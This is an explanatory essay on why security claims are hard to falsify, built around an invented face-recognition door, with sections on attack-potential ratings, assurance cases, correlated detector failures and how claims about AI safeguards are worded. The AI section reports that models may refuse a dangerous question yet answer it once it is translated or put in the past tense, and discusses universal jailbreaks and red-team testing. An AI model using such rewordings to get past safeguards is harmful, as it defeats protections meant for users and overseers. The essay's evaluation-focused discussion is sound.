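| This door is secure | A break-in |
| A depth camera is enough to make a door secure | A break-in through a door with a depth camera |
| A door without a depth camera is insecure | No possible observation |
| Somebody will break in through this door within a year | A year without a break-in |

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that someone will guess such a password, since it could still happen.

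*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies the same asymmetry to computer programs. (Π₁ and Σ₁ are logicians' labels for two kinds of statement.) It concludes that failing to find an attack is no assurance that none exists, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop searching.

Mathematical proof does not help to show that a precaution is necessary either, because the conclusion depends on what the designer assumes about the attacker. If the designer wrongly assumes that attackers *can't* do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, but if the designer wrongly assumes that they *can*, nothing will reveal it, and people will keep using a defence they don't need. For example, nothing would reveal that it was a mistake to assume that an enemy controls the door's cable.

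Herley considers the weaker claim that a measure improves security. Suppose a study finds that people who follow a piece of security advice suffer as many break-ins as people who don't. Supporters can reply that lifeboats make no difference until a ship sinks, that attackers happened to choose another route, or that the study was too small to detect a rare attack. Each reply may be correct, but if supporters would accept no result as evidence against the measure, nobody can test their claim.

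New attacks can add precautions to the list of security advice, but nothing removes them. Experts tell people to use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each would have to memorise 4,000 bits, plus 525 more to match the passwords to the accounts. In total, that is as hard as learning 1,362 digits of pi. Each password rule may be sufficient against one kind of attack, but treating them all as necessary gives people an impossible task.

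It is also hard to say which rules matter most. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about this. His slides for *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) give the example of Schneier, who in June 2009 agreed with a proposal that websites stop hiding passwords as people type them, and a week later wrote that he had probably been wrong.

### All possible attacks, or attacks this year

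One response to Herley is to define security by what attackers could do instead of what they will do. Herley quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who wrote that a secure system must defend against "all possible attacks, including those unknown to the defender". Under this definition, a tester who opens the door with a mask has shown that it is insecure, even if no criminal ever tries. But the definition doesn't help show that a depth camera is necessary. Nobody can observe that a door would resist all possible attacks, so nobody can identify a door that resists them without the camera.

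A time limit weakens Herley's argument much more, as he recognises. A company could claim that doors without depth cameras have twice as many break-ins per year as doors with them. If a large enough comparison found no difference, the claim would be wrong. The practical difficulty is the size of the comparison. If there were two break-ins a year per 1,000 doors without the camera and one per 1,000 with it, a one-year study would need about 23,500 doors of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

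Researchers can also test the reason for a precaution. Companies used to make employees change their passwords regularly, assuming this would lock out anyone who had stolen an old one. Herley and van Oorschot describe an experiment in which many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. This result removes much of the reason for requiring password changes, though it does not prove that they are useless. Herley and van Oorschot's statement about precautions, that there is "no way to argue one out", is therefore too strong, at least for those whose justification can be tested.

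Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a difference. For the depth camera, the claim could be that a door with the camera accepts nylon masks of employees less often than the same door without it. A laboratory can test that, and if the door accepts masks equally often either way, the company doesn't need to spend money on the camera.

### Rating the attacker's effort

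To make a testable claim about the door, its maker must say how much attacker effort the claim covers. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because after any break-in the maker can say that the attacker was unusually motivated.

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of computer products. Their *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) is the manual for evaluators, who rate attacks by attack potential. Henniger's *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems* defines attack potential as the minimum effort needed to create and carry out an attack. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the factors that go into the rating. The next table applies these factors to two invented attacks on the laboratory door.

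| Factor | Photo on a tablet | Silicone mask |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One hour | Three weeks |
| Expertise | None | A skilled mask maker |
| Knowledge of the product | None | How the fake detector works |
| Access to samples | None | A copy of the door's camera to practise on |
| Equipment | A tablet | A 3D scanner and moulding materials |
| Window of opportunity | A minute alone at the door | A minute alone at the door |

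Evaluators score each factor and add up the points, and a higher total means a more difficult attack. Henniger also uses attack trees, which break the attacker's goal into smaller ones. To open the door, an attacker could make a mask or forge a message on the cable. Making a mask takes several steps, and the effort for each adds to the total. But the attacker needs only one route and will probably take the easier one. If forging the message takes an afternoon, a camera that withstands three weeks of work on masks does not make the door any harder to open.

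A system with a high detection rate can still be fooled every time by a "golden fake". A document from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, therefore proposes separate measures of how well a system recognises fakes and how vulnerable it is to an attacker.

The rating shows how much effort is *enough* to defeat the product, but an attack that takes less effort than any the evaluators have found may exist. Ratings also involve judgement. Biometric iTC's *BIO PAD Toolbox Overview v1.0*, a guide to testing biometric products with fakes, lets evaluators change its suggested ratings if they report and justify the changes. The scope of an evaluation may also leave out some attacks. Common Criteria's *BIO PAD Toolbox Overview v1.1* covers only fakes that someone has made, not natural body parts such as dead eyes.

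If evaluators find no attack, the result means little unless readers know how hard the evaluators tried. The European standard EN 17640, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), defines the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task, so that an evaluation can take a fixed time. A buyer can then compare two products that withstood the same amount of skilled work.

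### Writing down the reasons for doubt

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Each step can have defeaters, which are stated reasons it might fail. The table shows part of a case for the claim that an outsider with a mask cannot open the laboratory door.

| Step in the argument | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| No mask opened the door in the laboratory's tests | The testers tried only a few materials | Outsiders test masks of their own choice |
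| The tests apply to the door on the wall | The maker has changed the software since | The company checks the version and repeats the tests after a change |
| An attacker has to get past the camera | The attacker forges a message on the cable | The lock accepts only signed messages with a fresh number |
| A guard would notice the mask | Nobody watches the corridor at night | The company locks the corridor at night |

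The answers to defeaters need evidence too. If the company says that it locks the corridor at night, someone should check whether it does. An unanswered defeater stays in the written case, where a buyer can see it, even though it does not prove the claim false. Some defeaters, such as the possibility of a fake that nobody has thought of, have no complete answer. The case should leave these open and allow for them in the estimate of risk.

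Schneier's law also applies to assurance cases, because anyone can write one with flaws they can't see. A developer who writes both the argument and the list of defeaters may leave out the most serious one, so it helps to pay outsiders to add to the list.

### When two layers are better than one

The maker may propose a second fake detector. If each detector misses 1 percent of fakes, the chance that both miss the same fake is

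P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

Suppose two detectors each miss 1 percent of fakes. If they fail independently, the second misses 1 percent of the fakes that the first misses, so together they miss 1 fake in 10,000. If they always fail on the same fakes, the second misses every fake that the first misses, so together they miss 1 in 100, no better than a single detector.

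Most pairs of detectors will be somewhere in between. Suppose 1 percent of fakes use a new material that each detector misses half the time, and each misses about 0.5 percent of the other fakes. If their misses are otherwise independent, each detector still misses about 1 percent of fakes overall, but only about 0.25 percent get past both. An attacker who learns about the new material will use nothing else and get past both detectors one time in four.

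The only way to find out whether two detectors fail independently is to test them together. By the rule of three, 300 independent attempts without a miss support an upper limit of 1 percent on one detector's miss rate. A maker who tests each detector this way and multiplies the two limits will claim that the pair misses at most 1 attack in 10,000. Supporting that claim by testing the pair directly would take 30,000 attempts without a miss, so nearly all of its apparent strength comes from the assumption of independence.

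Yudkowsky's seven hidden keys fail because an attacker who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and will then find the other five. Extra layers can even make a system weaker, since the code that hides the fourth key may contain a bug that exposes the disk. MIRI's dialogue describes backups as useful but recommends at least one main defence that is strong by itself.

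Two detectors trained on the same collection of masks will probably share weaknesses. A face check and a card with a secret key share fewer, since a mask doesn't reveal the key and stealing the card doesn't help an attacker pass the face check. A colleague could still defeat both by photographing the victim and taking the card from a desk.

### How people word claims about AI safeguards

Anthropic says nobody has found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, while the UK institute researcher reported that every leading model remained open to some jailbreak. These claims can both be true, because an attack can work on some requests without being universal. How reassuring Anthropic's statement is depends on the testing behind it.

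*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out how much testing different claims require. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. One of the weaker claims it can make is that its test has doubled the odds that a model is safe rather than harmful at some given rate. If the test detects only half of the harm, ruling for safety at those odds against a model that does harm once in 100 tries takes 138 tries in which no harm is detected. Against a model that does harm once in 100,000 tries, it takes 138,629. A laboratory that ran only 100,000 tries could not support even this weak claim about the rarer harm.

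The paper also distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding harm more generally. A model may refuse a dangerous question but answer it when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. The paper therefore recommends that testers report how much better new attacks work than known ones.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that claims about AI need conditions because developers keep discovering new things about their systems. One example is the claim that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents within approved companies. Although this specifies a use and a setting, the paper treats it as a placeholder for more specific claims. Another example, that a new version is at least as safe as the old one on relevant tests, is easier to check, but both versions may share a weakness that the tests do not cover.

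Even a precise claim can become outdated without anyone noticing. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model can keep its public name while its developer changes the parameters, the safety filters or the hardware it runs on. A test result for last month's version may not apply to this month's, so a claim needs to identify the exact version tested.

People may also accept a claim for reasons other than its evidence. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that safety claims about general-purpose AI became acceptable because of the practices built around tools such as red teaming, not because the tools can provide the desired guarantees. A customer who hears that a red team tested a model should still ask what the team was able to find.

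### A claim the door's maker could defend

Suppose testers make fakes of 60 employees with each of five methods and try each of the 300 fakes once. None opens the door. Two experts then spend four 40-hour weeks attacking a copy of the door, with full information about its design, and also fail. The maker could replace "there is zero chance of fooling this face-recognition door" with the following claim.

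| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider with photographs of an employee, but without an employee's card or help from staff |
| Effort | Up to ten hours of work by someone as skilled as the two experts, with ordinary mask-making equipment |
| Tests | No success with 60 fakes of each of five named types, or in 320 hours of expert attack |
| Limit | At most a 5 percent chance of success for a new fake of each tested type, and at most a 9 percent chance that the attacker finds another way in, each with 95 percent confidence |
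| Period | Twelve months from the test, for the named camera and software version |
| Withdrawal | The claim ends early if the maker changes the camera or software, or if anyone demonstrates an attack within these limits |
| After a break | The maker warns customers within a day, and the company switches to cards and a guard until outsiders have tested a repair |

The 5 percent comes from applying the rule of three to 60 fakes of each type. It assumes that the attacker's fakes resemble the testers' in quality and that employees' results are independent of one another. The 9 percent comes from the experts' search. If people of their skill find attacks at a constant rate, 320 hours without success put an upper limit on that rate of about one discovery per 107 hours. Ten hours of work then have at most about a 9 percent chance of producing an attack, and the limit for a 40-hour week is 31 percent.

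A maker may not want to advertise these percentages, which are much less impressive than "zero chance". More testing could lower them, but the experts would need about 3,000 hours without a successful attack to bring the ten-hour limit down to 1 percent. The maker could also add the card check, which would help against an outsider with a mask even if the camera's weaknesses remained unknown.

The buyer still has to compare the attacker described in the claim with the people who might want to break in. If the buyer mainly fears theft by its own staff, this claim covers the wrong attacker, however good the tests were. The maker must also settle the description of the attacker before anyone breaks in. Otherwise the maker could defend the claim after every break-in by saying that the intruder did not count.

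The last row affects how much harm a mistake will do. If an intruder could do ruinous damage in one night, a warning to customers within a day will come too late, so the company should keep its most valuable things behind a second lock that does not depend on the same camera, cable or card as the first.
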